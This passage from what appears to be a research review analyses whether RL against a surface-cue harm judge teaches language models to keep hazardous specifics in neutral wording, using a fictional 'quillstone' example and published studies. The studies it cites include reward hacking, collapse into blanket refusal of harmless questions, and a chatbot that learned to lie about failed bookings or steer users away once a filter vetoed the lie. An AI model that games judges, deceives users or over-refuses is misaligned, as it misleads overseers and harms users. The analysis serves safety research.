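Production systems differ on this point. Yuan and colleagues use a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. They expect that when a full answer would get a low safety score, the model will instead help by offering safe alternatives. That depends on dangerous specifics lowering the safety score. If a dangerous recipe in plain language scored as safe, the reward would still favor the full answer for its helpfulness.

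*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek assigned each general query to either a safety set or a helpfulness set and used only the matching reward model. A full recipe in reply to a safety query would get no helpfulness reward, so the second premise fails there, at least directly. But the same network also learns from the helpfulness queries, and a habit of giving detailed answers might carry over to safety queries.

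The third premise matters because the formula multiplies starting probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. An answer that starts out very rare can also stay rare. Suppose the plain recipe starts at 0.05% instead of 5%, with the lurid recipe making up the difference. Ideal training with β at 0.25 multiplies the plain recipe's share more than thirteenfold, but only to 0.7%. The policy then gives mostly vague answers (60%) and refusals (36%), and only about 3% of its answers contain the specifics. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same effect in training on reasoning problems, where answers that are rare under the starting policy can stay suppressed even when they earn a reward.

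Rare answers are also less likely to be sampled at all. If plain recipes make up 5% of answers, a group of eight samples has a 34% chance of including at least one, and a group of 16, the size Guo and colleagues used in their first stage, has a 56% chance. If they make up 0.05%, the chance in a group of eight is about 0.4%.

A low starting share isn't a reliable protection, though. *SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting policy alone can't be used to predict the onset of reward hacking, which it defines as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the reward. A policy that rarely exploits the reward at first may learn how and then do it much more often. Even with the same starting policy, changing the order of the training tasks, the number of samples or the learning rate can alter the course of training considerably.

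### The race between high-reward answers

The fourth premise is that training at first favors refusals and vague answers over the plain recipe. We can roughly measure how strongly training pushes the policy toward each type of answer by multiplying that answer's share of samples by the gap between its reward and the average. At the start, the average reward is −0.325, which gives 0.098 for refusals, 0.094 for vague answers and 0.046 for the plain recipe. The plain recipe has the highest reward, but the policy rarely samples it, so early training pushes about twice as hard toward each of the two safer answers.

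Once the average reward later rises above 0, refusals score below average and training starts to make them less likely. The same happens to vague answers once the average passes 0.3. The plain recipe never scores below average, because no answer in the table has a higher reward. If the policy keeps sampling it for long enough, it should become the dominant answer, though the KL penalty limits this shift.

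But the policy may settle on something else before then. If it learns to refuse every time, the answers in each group are identical and no longer give a learning signal. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent, and calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent in a large set of mathematics problems. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also predicts that a small β can drive a policy to put nearly all its probability on a few highly rewarded answers, because the network can't represent the ideal distribution. Its analysis covers rewards of 0 or 1, but a policy that collapsed onto vague answers in this way would have little chance of discovering the plain recipe.

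In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how long a model takes to discover other flaws in a judge. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following and healthcare tasks. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a feature the researchers had chosen: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Each run used one feature, and the runs covered eight combinations of feature and task.

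The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers defined the onset by the growing gap between the two rewards and the spread of the feature among high-scoring answers, and it ranged from step 68 to step 478. They suspect that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the model to find in the time available.

Much of the difference in timing was associated with how common the feature was early on in good answers compared with bad ones. The researchers expressed this as an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in good answers.

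| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Healthcare | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Healthcare | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Healthcare | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset. A feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as the model improves, so the model has more chances to earn the bonus. Neutral wording probably resembles the cases with an early onset, because good answers to ordinary questions usually have it. This is a guess, since the experiment contained no harmful requests and rewarded the model for adding a feature, not for removing alarming words.

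After the onset, the feature that was easier for the model to produce spread faster. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words every time but the format in only 66% of attempts. During training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Most language models can easily rewrite a recipe in plain language, so difficulty is unlikely to delay sanitized hazard for long.

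A short training run can end before any of this happens. Guo and colleagues used rewards based on human-style preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their second stage, because more steps with such rewards could lead to reward hacking. They relied much less on the KL penalty, which they set to 0.001 in the first stage. On the quillstone example's reward scale, the optimum at that value would multiply the odds between the plain recipe and the vague answer by e³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰. No real run gets near that optimum, so the outcome depends heavily on which answers the run finds first and when it stops.

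They also replaced the reference policy, from which the KL penalty measures distance, with the latest policy every 400 steps. This weakens the penalty further. If each 400-step stretch reached its optimum, two stretches with β at 0.25 would have the same effect as one with β at 0.125, because the exponentials multiply.

### Correcting the judge

The prediction also depends on the judge's mistake lasting. If developers noticed the plain recipes and corrected the judge to give them a harm score of 0.9, the reward for those recipes would fall from 0.6 to −0.8, and the next updates would make them less likely, along with the lurid ones. The correction works only while the policy still samples other answers.

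Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, show how much correcting the reward can help in programming tasks where a model can cheat on the tests it sees. Llama-3.1-8B cheated in 3.8% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 56.9% after training against a fixed reward model. The researchers then trained another model to look for exploits and retrained the reward model on what it found. When they ran the training again, cheating fell to 32.3%. It fell to 18.4% when, instead of retraining the reward model, they added a detector that cut the reward for suspicious answers. Both corrections came before the final training run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge is corrected halfway through training.

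*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a stronger guarantee. Under its assumptions, the best policy for a repaired reward does no worse on the true reward than the starting policy. For quillstone, that would rule out the case where β is 0.1 and the specifics become more common than before training, but not the milder case where they fall from 55% to 42%.

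### No intent to deceive

Like reward hacking in general, sanitized hazard doesn't require a scheming model. The calculations above use only a table of four probabilities and their rewards, yet the plain recipe's share rises from 5% to 40%. A model that reasons about its training might reach the same answer deliberately, but the argument doesn't assume this.

Formal accounts of reward hacking leave out intent as well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under this definition, a true reward and a proxy are "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The paper assumes only a search process that tends towards higher proxy reward, such as the usual method for training neural networks. The quillstone reward meets the definition. Always giving the plain recipe earns an average of 0.6 and always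 refusing earns 0, but anyone who wants the bells to stay quiet would prefer always refusing.

This definition is broad. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose answers at random, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any imperfect harm judge is therefore hackable in their sense. This shows that training against such a judge could make things worse, but not how likely that is, so the argument for sanitized hazard needs its more specific premises.

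*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that, under five assumptions, an optimized system will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. The assumptions include that quality has many dimensions, that an evaluation covers only some of them, and that effort is limited. The result holds for any training method, including constitutional training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise notes that such neglect can arise without a malicious agent.

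For a surface-cue judge, the neglected dimension would be the removal of hazardous specifics. Neglect alone predicts only that training would do little to remove them, but the helpfulness score also rewards the policy for keeping them. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a second problem, in which a simplified evaluator gives the same score to very different behaviors. If a judge scored a plain recipe and an encyclopedia entry the same, the helpfulness score would determine which one training favored, and a user who asked how to wake quillstone would probably find the recipe more helpful.

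## When would training produce refusals or safe answers instead?

Refusing competes with rewording as a way to get a good score from a harm judge. Language models can usually already refuse when this stage of training begins, and one stock sentence works for every harmful prompt. A neutrally worded harmful answer has to be different for each prompt, and even a judge that relies on surface cues may rate it slightly harmful. If refusals are easier to find and score better, training should settle on them, and sanitized hazards should stay rare.

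The best argument against the prediction is that training could produce refusals or safe answers instead, and several research groups have seen training drift towards refusal. But a bare refusal scores nothing for helpfulness, so the argument depends on which qualities are rewarded and on how harmful the judge rates a full answer in neutral language.

### Changing the reward or the judge

The quillstone example combined a joint reward with a surface-cue judge. Two reruns each change one of these conditions and keep the same starting shares, harm weight of 2 and KL weight of 0.25.

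One rerun uses a penalty-only reward, R = −2J. This lowers the plain recipe's reward from 0.6 to −0.4, below the refusal's 0. The other rerun keeps the joint reward but uses a content-aware judge, which assigns harm scores of 0.9 to each recipe, 0.1 to the vague answer and 0 to the refusal. The rewards are then −0.8 for each recipe, 0.2 for the vague answer and 0 for the refusal.

| Answer | Starting share | Joint reward, surface-cue judge | Penalty-only reward, surface-cue judge | Joint reward, content-aware judge |
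|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming full (lurid recipe) | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Neutral full (plain recipe) | 5% | 40.2% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Vague | 15% | 36.4% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| Refusal | 30% | 21.9% | 73.0% | 45.7% |

With either change alone, the prediction fails here. The share of answers containing the specifics falls from 55% to about 2.5% with the penalty-only reward and to 3.4% with the content-aware judge.

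The penalty-only run still shifts the wording. Both recipes were equally helpful, so dropping the helpfulness score doesn't change the gap between their rewards, and plain recipes end up outnumbering lurid ones by 27 to 1, as they did with the joint reward. Dangerous answers become rare, but nearly all that remain use the plain wording that the judge fails to flag.

A weaker KL penalty now helps, because it allows more optimization, which strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward. With β at 0.1, the specifics appear in 0.3% of answers in the penalty-only run and about 0.01% in the content-aware run.

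The judge doesn't have to be fully content-aware. The plain recipe earns more than the vague answer only if its extra helpfulness outweighs the extra penalty:

H(plain) − H(vague) > λ × (J(plain) − J(vague))

With the original numbers, this condition is 0.6 > 2 × (J(plain) − 0.05), which holds as long as the plain recipe's harm score is below 0.35. The surface-cue judge scored it 0.2. A moderately better judge would score it above 0.35, making the vague answer the better choice.

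A developer could also keep the flawed judge and raise the harm weight, λ. When λ is above 4, the vague answer earns more reward than the plain recipe, and when it is above 8, a refusal earns the most. At 10, ideal training gives 75% refusals and 0.2% plain recipes. This works only because the judge scores the plain recipe as slightly more harmful than the safer answers. If it gave every neutral answer the same harm score, raising the weight would not change how those answers rank against each other.

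A large weight also increases the penalty from the judge's false alarms, so the model may start refusing harmless requests. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this problem in training models that read images and text. Its reward weights safety, helpfulness and unnecessary refusals separately. In early experiments, safety and unnecessary refusals had about equal weights, and the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The final version gives safety a much larger weight.

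### When refusing takes over

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, saw what happens when a safety score is almost the only reward. They began with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and gave it some light training on about 3,600 examples from DeepSeek-R1 so that it would reason before answering. They then trained it with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt and setting the KL weight to 0.001. The safety reward came from OpenAI Moderation, which scores a text for harassment, violence and other categories of harm. If J is the highest of these scores for the final answer, then

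safety reward = 1 if J is below 0.1, and 1 − J otherwise

The only other part of the reward was a check that the model had marked off its reasoning correctly.

When all the prompts were harmful, the reward quickly leveled off, the responses became much shorter and the model resorted to refusals. It also refused harmless questions. Asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that the user might want to injure another player and declined to explain. If the earlier training had included examples with empty reasoning, the model stopped reasoning and gave a one-line refusal. Kim and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the model earned a high safety reward by becoming useless.

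The cutoff at 0.1 matters for sanitized hazard because every answer scoring below it earns the same reward. If Moderation gave the plain recipe a score of 0.2, the recipe would earn 0.8, less than the 1 a refusal earns. If Moderation gave it 0.05, the plain recipe, the vague answer and the refusal would all earn 1. With such a small KL weight, ideal training would nearly eliminate the lurid recipe and divide its 50% among the other three in proportion to their starting shares. Refusals would rise from 30% to 60%, but plain recipes would also double, from 5% to 10%. Such low scores are plausible, since Moderation missed most of the successful attacks in Wan and colleagues' comparison. A penalty-only reward doesn't encourage the policy to add specifics, but it can't remove them from answers that the judge already scores as safe.

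In the actual runs, refusals took over, as Kim and colleagues had expected.

Bai, Jones and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2022. Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

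Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, likewise list overcautious answers as a form of reward hacking, along with answers that copy a good style but lack substance. They developed a reward model that filters out features irrelevant to human preferences, and compared the resulting policies with those from a standard reward model. For Llama2-7B on harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers in 63.6% of comparisons and the standard method's in 7.6%. When the standard method included a KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, the gap shrank to 34.9% against 28.4%. The penalty seems to have prevented much of the damage, although GPT-4 judged overall quality and overcaution was only one possible fault.

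### Rewarding helpfulness on other prompts

Kim and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding harmless prompts, half of them ordinary requests and half ambiguous ones that sound harmful but aren't. A general preference model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored replies to these prompts for helpfulness, while Moderation continued to score replies to harmful prompts. The researchers call the full method TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). When they varied the proportion of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, a higher proportion made the model safer but also made it refuse more and reason less.

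TARS never applies both a helpfulness reward and a harm penalty to the same prompt. The prediction's second premise therefore does not hold, at least not directly, and the same is true of DeepSeek's setup.

An ablation, a variant that changes one part of the method to see what it contributes, came closer to the prediction's conditions. It used the preference model to score replies to harmful prompts as well, apparently in place of the Moderation score, so a single score had to reflect both helpfulness and safety. The resulting models made nearly the same trade-off between safety and refusal as TARS did, but over a narrower range. If rewarding helpfulness on harmful prompts strongly favored full answers, these models should have been noticeably less safe. But the preference model may have scored refusals higher than dangerous answers, in which case it didn't reward dangerous detail.

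The TARS evaluation could have missed some sanitized hazards. It used the HarmBench classifier to judge answers to 400 harmful requests under four kinds of attack, and separately measured how often the models refused harmless requests. One strength was that this classifier was not the judge used in training. It caught most of the harmful answers written in a news tone in Eiras and colleagues' test, so the results should have shown it if TARS had turned most refusals into plain recipes. The classifier could still have missed a minority of such answers, and nobody counted the specifics left in the neutral answers that passed.

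The length of the answers also doesn't show whether they keep dangerous detail. On a separate set of harmful prompts, a TARS model's replies about crimes averaged 249 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than a stock refusal needs. The extra text could be explanation, safe alternatives or remaining dangerous detail.

Kim and Kumar (2026) built on this work in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They again mixed in harmless prompts to stop the model collapsing into refusals. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer, so that the model would consider dangerous interpretations before deciding how to respond. Moderation scored both parts. Answer safety leveled off early in training, while the reasoning kept getting more harmful. With separate rewards for the two parts, the final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety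 and willingness to help, compared with 0.892 for training on answer safety alone.

In one test, Kim and Kumar gave each model harmful reasoning to continue and used Moderation to score the final answer. The new model's safety score was 0.901 on one set of prompts, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answer safety. But Moderation had also supplied the training reward, so a policy that had learned to exploit its blind spots would do well on this test too. They also used HarmBench prompts and ordinary attacks, and the example response they print ends in a plain refusal.

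The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a judge that classifies whether the model answered, refused or "pivoted" to something else, rather than rating how harmful the answer is. On harmful requests, refusals and pivots pass and answers fail. On harmless requests, only answers pass. Neutral wording would be little help against a judge like this, because a plain recipe is still obviously an answer to a question about waking quillstone. It might pass only if the judge mistook it for a pivot.

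Reflection used one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones, so the training still penalized unnecessary refusals. Even so, reinforcement learning made its teacher model more cautious in general. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to their previous rate, and answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Using this teacher to train the final model reversed much of the change, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. In an earlier comparison, a teacher with 501 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) made 48.7% fewer unnecessary refusals than one with 100 billion, but handled harmful requests slightly worse. Refusing too much may therefore be partly a limitation of small models, and TARS used a very small one.

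### Safe-completion training

Safe-completion training is harder to reconcile with the prediction, because it rewards helpfulness on harmful prompts and still seems to produce safer models. Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score h by a safety score s to get the reward. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one.

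Giving refusals credit for good alternatives makes it harder for a plain recipe to earn the higher reward. Suppose someone asks how to wake quillstone, and the policy refuses but explains how to apply to the keepers' guild. If this scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.5. If safety s is 1 − J, where J is the judge's harm score, the plain recipe earns 0.8 with the surface-cue judge and 0.1 with the content-aware one, so it beats the helpful refusal only with the surface-cue judge. The two responses earn the same reward when the recipe's harm score is 0.5. If the helpful refusal earned 0.7 instead, it would beat any plain recipe with a harm score above 0.3, so the judge could be less accurate and the refusal would still earn more.

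Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two otherwise matching models, one with each method. They also compared o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method because o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differ in many other ways.

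An automatic grader rated responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 scored 10 percentage points higher than o3 for safety on malicious requests and 9 points higher on dual-use requests, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on malicious ones.

People also compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers independently judged each pair, without knowing which model wrote which answer or seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and the table counts 2 or 3 as safe.

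| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged more helpful than its pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled experiment, the share of answers that human reviewers rated 0, the clearest failures, was a third lower with safe-completion training. GPT-5's share was half of o3's. These ratings come closest to a human measure of severity, but the reviewers were rating safety in general. A reasoning model graded severity directly, on a four-level scale that combined how bad the harm would be with how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

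### Does lower severity count against the prediction?

These results are good evidence against the broad claim that rewarding helpfulness on harmful prompts will always preserve dangerous details. The prediction is narrower because it also requires a judge that weighs wording above specifics, and OpenAI's safety score is meant to do the opposite. The content-aware rerun likewise leads to vague answers and refusals. Yuan and colleagues did not test the prediction, since they compared safe-completions with refusal training instead of running the same joint reward with a surface-cue judge.

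One pair of published answers does show a change in content. o3 answered a technical question about pyrotechnics with the figures the user wanted. GPT-5 left them out, explained why, and referred the user to professional standards and licensed experts. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often GPT-5 responds this way.

The averages are harder to interpret. If the severity grader is sensitive to wording, it will rate a plain recipe as less severe than a lurid one. A grader might also mark the plain recipe as safe, which would remove it from the severity figures, since they cover only answers graded unsafe. The helpfulness scores have a similar problem. Among answers graded safe in the controlled experiment, safe-completion training raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than a point on a four-point scale. Yuan and colleagues attribute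 this to safety advice, alternatives and permitted information, which is the most natural explanation. But a grader that missed dangerous details in neutral prose would also record those answers as both safe and more helpful.

This is less of a worry because the human ratings point in the same direction. Still, the reviewers were experienced in general knowledge work and may not have known which technical details would help someone cause harm.

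The controlled experiment also had a small exception, in which the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests. The prediction implies more failures on such requests, because the reward encourages the model to offer more than a refusal. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. That could mean the answers contained fewer dangerous details, or only that they sounded milder.

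### Leaks in vague answers and safe alternatives

The quillstone reruns assume that vague answers are harmless, but real ones may not be. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each containing benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. High-level answers made up 22% of the replies to dual-use requests, and an automatic grader often rated them unsafe. Even without step-by-step instructions, they could reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were rated unsafe much less often.

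Models were most consistently safe when users asked for a plan or procedure, and less so when they asked for an explanation or help with troubleshooting. Uppaal and colleagues point out that an explanation can be harmful in less obvious ways, for instance by describing how something fails. In Oshel, a model that refused to give a recipe might still explain why a piece of quillstone on green felt had failed to wake.

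Replies that offer a constructive alternative can also be unsafe. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changed a model's internal activity while it was writing, with no further training, so that it would begin with a refusal and move on to a constructive alternative. The share of Llama-3.1's replies to harmful requests that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. Of those replies, the share that GPT-4o judged unsafe rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Replies that offered an alternative but were still unsafe therefore rose from about 2% to about 13% of the total. The total number of unsafe replies may have risen by less, because some of these may have replaced replies that were unsafe and offered no alternative.

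The refusal at the start seems to have helped. When Kwon and colleagues encouraged alternatives without encouraging a refusal, 24.9% of the replies that offered an alternative were unsafe. Qwen2.5, which already offered alternatives about 90% of the time, changed much less, and its unsafe share rose from 6.1% to 8.0%.

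## Has any experiment observed it directly?

No study found so far has observed sanitized hazard directly. Several safety-training experiments could have produced it without anyone noticing, because the researchers scored each answer's overall safety and didn't count the specifics left in it. Direct evidence would have to meet four criteria:

1. Researchers train a model against a harm judge.
2. They measure the hazardous specifics independently of that judge.
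3. The wording becomes less alarming during training while the specifics stay.
4. Nothing in the training rewards concealment itself.

### Why the criteria are this strict

It is still unknown whether a harm judge's scores cause a model to start rewording dangerous answers. Eiras and colleagues had a model reword such answers to test judges. This shows that a model can do it when asked, but it doesn't show that a judge's scores would cause it.

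Independent measurement matters because a judge that scores the plain recipe as safe during training will do so again during evaluation. Switching to another judge helps only if the new one doesn't have the same weakness. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) gives an example of that weakness. The researchers collected answers to 100 harmful requests from a Qwen language model trained to use search, under an attack meant to draw out more than simple refusals. Two people and a language-model judge rated the answers for safety from 1 to 5, and the people's ratings were consistently lower. The judge's written explanations suggest this was partly because it sometimes overrated answers that phrased harmful content neutrally, even when they clearly helped with the request. The study didn't compare two wordings of the same answer, but this kind of error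 would hide a sanitized hazard from an evaluation.

Researchers would also have to compare wording only among answers that still contain the specifics, since the average answer can sound milder because the model refuses more often. Some of the specifics may disappear, as they did in the quillstone example, but a real training run in which judged harm fell much further than the share of answers with the specifics would still be strong evidence for the prediction.

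Deliberately rewarding a model for hiding harm shows only that the model can be taught to hide it. This doesn't test the prediction, which is about developers who want to reduce harm but accidentally reward models for hiding it better.

### Research papers and system cards

No paper found so far meets all four criteria. Papers on safety training usually fall short on measurement. They report safety scores, refusal rates and helpfulness, but a judge that misses neutral detail could produce the same figures whether the model gave dangerous instructions in neutral language or only encyclopedia-level information. The lack of a positive case is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction. If an experiment counted dangerous details before and after training and they disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence against it.

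A case could also appear in a system card, the safety report that a laboratory publishes with a new model. The summaries of two Anthropic system cards from 2026 include related findings. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled single harmful requests well, but that its responses in longer conversations tended to be lengthier and more detailed than desirable. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but that it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

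Too much detail is a complaint about content, not tone, but these remarks alone don't separate wording from specifics or trace the problem to a judge used in training. The negative answer applies only to research papers. The detailed sections of these and other cards may contain better evidence, and a laboratory could have seen sanitized hazards in its own training runs without publishing them.

### A filter that led to subtler manipulation

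The nearest case is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users, because an experiment on real people would have been costly and ethically difficult. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety.

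In each round of training, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and the researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) to make the well-rated behavior more likely and the badly rated behavior less likely. Unlike GRPO, KTO doesn't need several answers to the same prompt, only a good or bad label on each conversation. The researchers set up four kinds of task, each with ratings that a chatbot could exploit.

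| Task | What the user wants | What the ratings favored | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for doing something harmful | Encouragement | To encourage the user and leave out the drawbacks |
| Booking | A ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot sees | Not mentioning the error | To say that the booking succeeded |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Persuading the user to try it, because the simulated user then enjoys it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
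| Politics | An answer to a question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model at first behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. KTO finds new behavior only through random sampling, yet the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme, so its rarity at the start gave little protection here. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior from the same kind of training. When only 2% of the users in the therapy task rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

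Williams and colleagues then added a harm judge. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each update and vetoed the harmful ones, under four schemes:

- **General prompt:** the judge decided whether the chatbot's behavior was harmful, and the researchers discarded the conversations it vetoed.
- **Constitution:** the judge made the same decision using a prompt modeled on a written constitution.
- **Five-point scale:** the judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any conversation above 2.
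- **Negative examples:** the judge used the general prompt, but the vetoed conversations went into training as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced harm, but no scheme was clearly the best. The five-point scale and the negative examples each had advantages, but these didn't accumulate when the researchers combined the two. The filters worked less well than the researchers expected, even after several revisions that gave the judge more help than planned.

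In the booking task, the chatbot trained on ratings alone learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. With filtering, it stopped telling this lie and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had vetoed the lies but not the discouragement. Mentioning the error still tended to earn a bad rating, so filtering did not make honesty more rewarding.

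This case resembles the quillstone example in how the two signals interacted. The ratings favored hiding the failed booking, the filter removed one way of hiding it, and training produced another way that satisfied both. Either way, the user never hears about the error. But the harm changed along with the wording. Someone who believes in a ticket that doesn't exist may end up stranded at the airport, while someone who drops the trip is harmed less. The plain recipe, by contrast, is exactly as dangerous as the lurid one.

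The judge's role was also different. Under three of the four schemes, it only removed conversations from the training data and didn't penalize the model for producing them. This may help explain why, in the therapy and politics tasks, the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained after the filter had removed much of the harmful behavior. That result doesn't fit the prediction, because the training data looked milder than the resulting model, whereas sanitized hazard would make the model's own answers look milder.

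The measurements weren't independent either, because GPT-4o-mini did the filtering and also scored most of the reported behaviors. Only the users' ratings and, in the advice task, whether the user took the harmful action came directly from the simulation. Since the harm was manipulation, there were no technical details to count.

The gap between score and harm was clearer when Williams and colleagues, instead of filtering, mixed public safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy task, but it improved the model's results on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was. The tests used different prompts from the training, though, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had learned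 to disguise its harmful answers.

Both models in this experiment are old, and a current judge might well notice a chatbot steering users away from a booking. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an opening refusal misled GPT-4o-mini far more often than the newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

### A penalty for toxic answers

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke et al., 2023) measured harm independently of the judge. People labelled answers as toxic or not, and the researchers checked what share of the toxic ones automatic classifiers missed. The miss rates in the table are averages over five classifiers. The last column multiplies the previous two to give the share of all answers that were both toxic and missed.

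| Training | Toxic answers | Toxic answers that classifiers missed | Toxic and missed, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54% | 77% | 41% |
| Classifier penalty alone | 21% | 86% | 18% |
| Classifier penalty and a reward for implicit toxicity | 59% | 87% | 51% |

The penalty alone made the model much less toxic. Toxic answers that classifiers could detect fell from about 13% of all answers to 3%, and those they missed fell from 41% to 18%. The miss rate rose because the detectable answers fell by a larger proportion. The penalty-only run of the quillstone example showed the same pattern.

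When training also rewarded implicit toxicity, the toxicity stayed, and about half of all answers were both toxic and undetected. This supports the premise that harmful content persists only if something in the reward encourages it. Training with a flawed judge alone reduced the harm, including much of the harm the judge couldn't detect.

This isn't a spontaneous case, however, because the added reward was for hidden toxicity itself, whereas a helpfulness score rewards useful detail in any wording. The model had also learned to produce hidden toxicity before reinforcement learning began, so even the run with the penalty alone didn't start from an ordinary policy. Toxicity is an imperfect stand-in for hazardous specifics, because it depends partly on wording.

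### Training runs since then

Newer experiments use guard models as rewards and combine them directly with helpfulness. The closest training experiment is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces guard models built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. The researchers used the 4-billion-parameter guard as a harm judge to train Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts. To keep a learning signal, they left out prompts for which eight sampled answers were all safe or all unsafe.

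One run used a guard-only reward of 1 if the guard labelled both the answer and the reasoning before it safe, and 0 otherwise. Another used a joint reward based on a helpfulness score, *h*, from a separate model.

| Response | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| The guard labels the answer or its reasoning unsafe | *h* or −10, whichever is lower |
| The response is a refusal | *h* or −5, whichever is lower |
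| Anything else | *h* |

This comes very close to the conditions in the prediction. Refusing was the easy option in the quillstone example, but here a refusal can never earn more than −5. A plain recipe would earn its full helpfulness score if the guard passed it, but whether the guard would do so is unknown. The guard's F1 score, which counts both missed harm and false alarms, averaged 83.7 out of 100 on seven English test sets of answers. The guard therefore makes mistakes, but the score doesn't show whether wording causes them.

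The researchers used the large model Qwen3-235B and WildGuard as judges for the evaluation, rather than their own guard. The table gives the results for the mode in which the model answers without reasoning first.

| Model | Refusals | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before safety training | 12.9% | 47.5% | 64.7% |
| After training with the guard-only reward | 96.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
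| After training with the joint reward | 5.3% | 86.5% | 98.1% |

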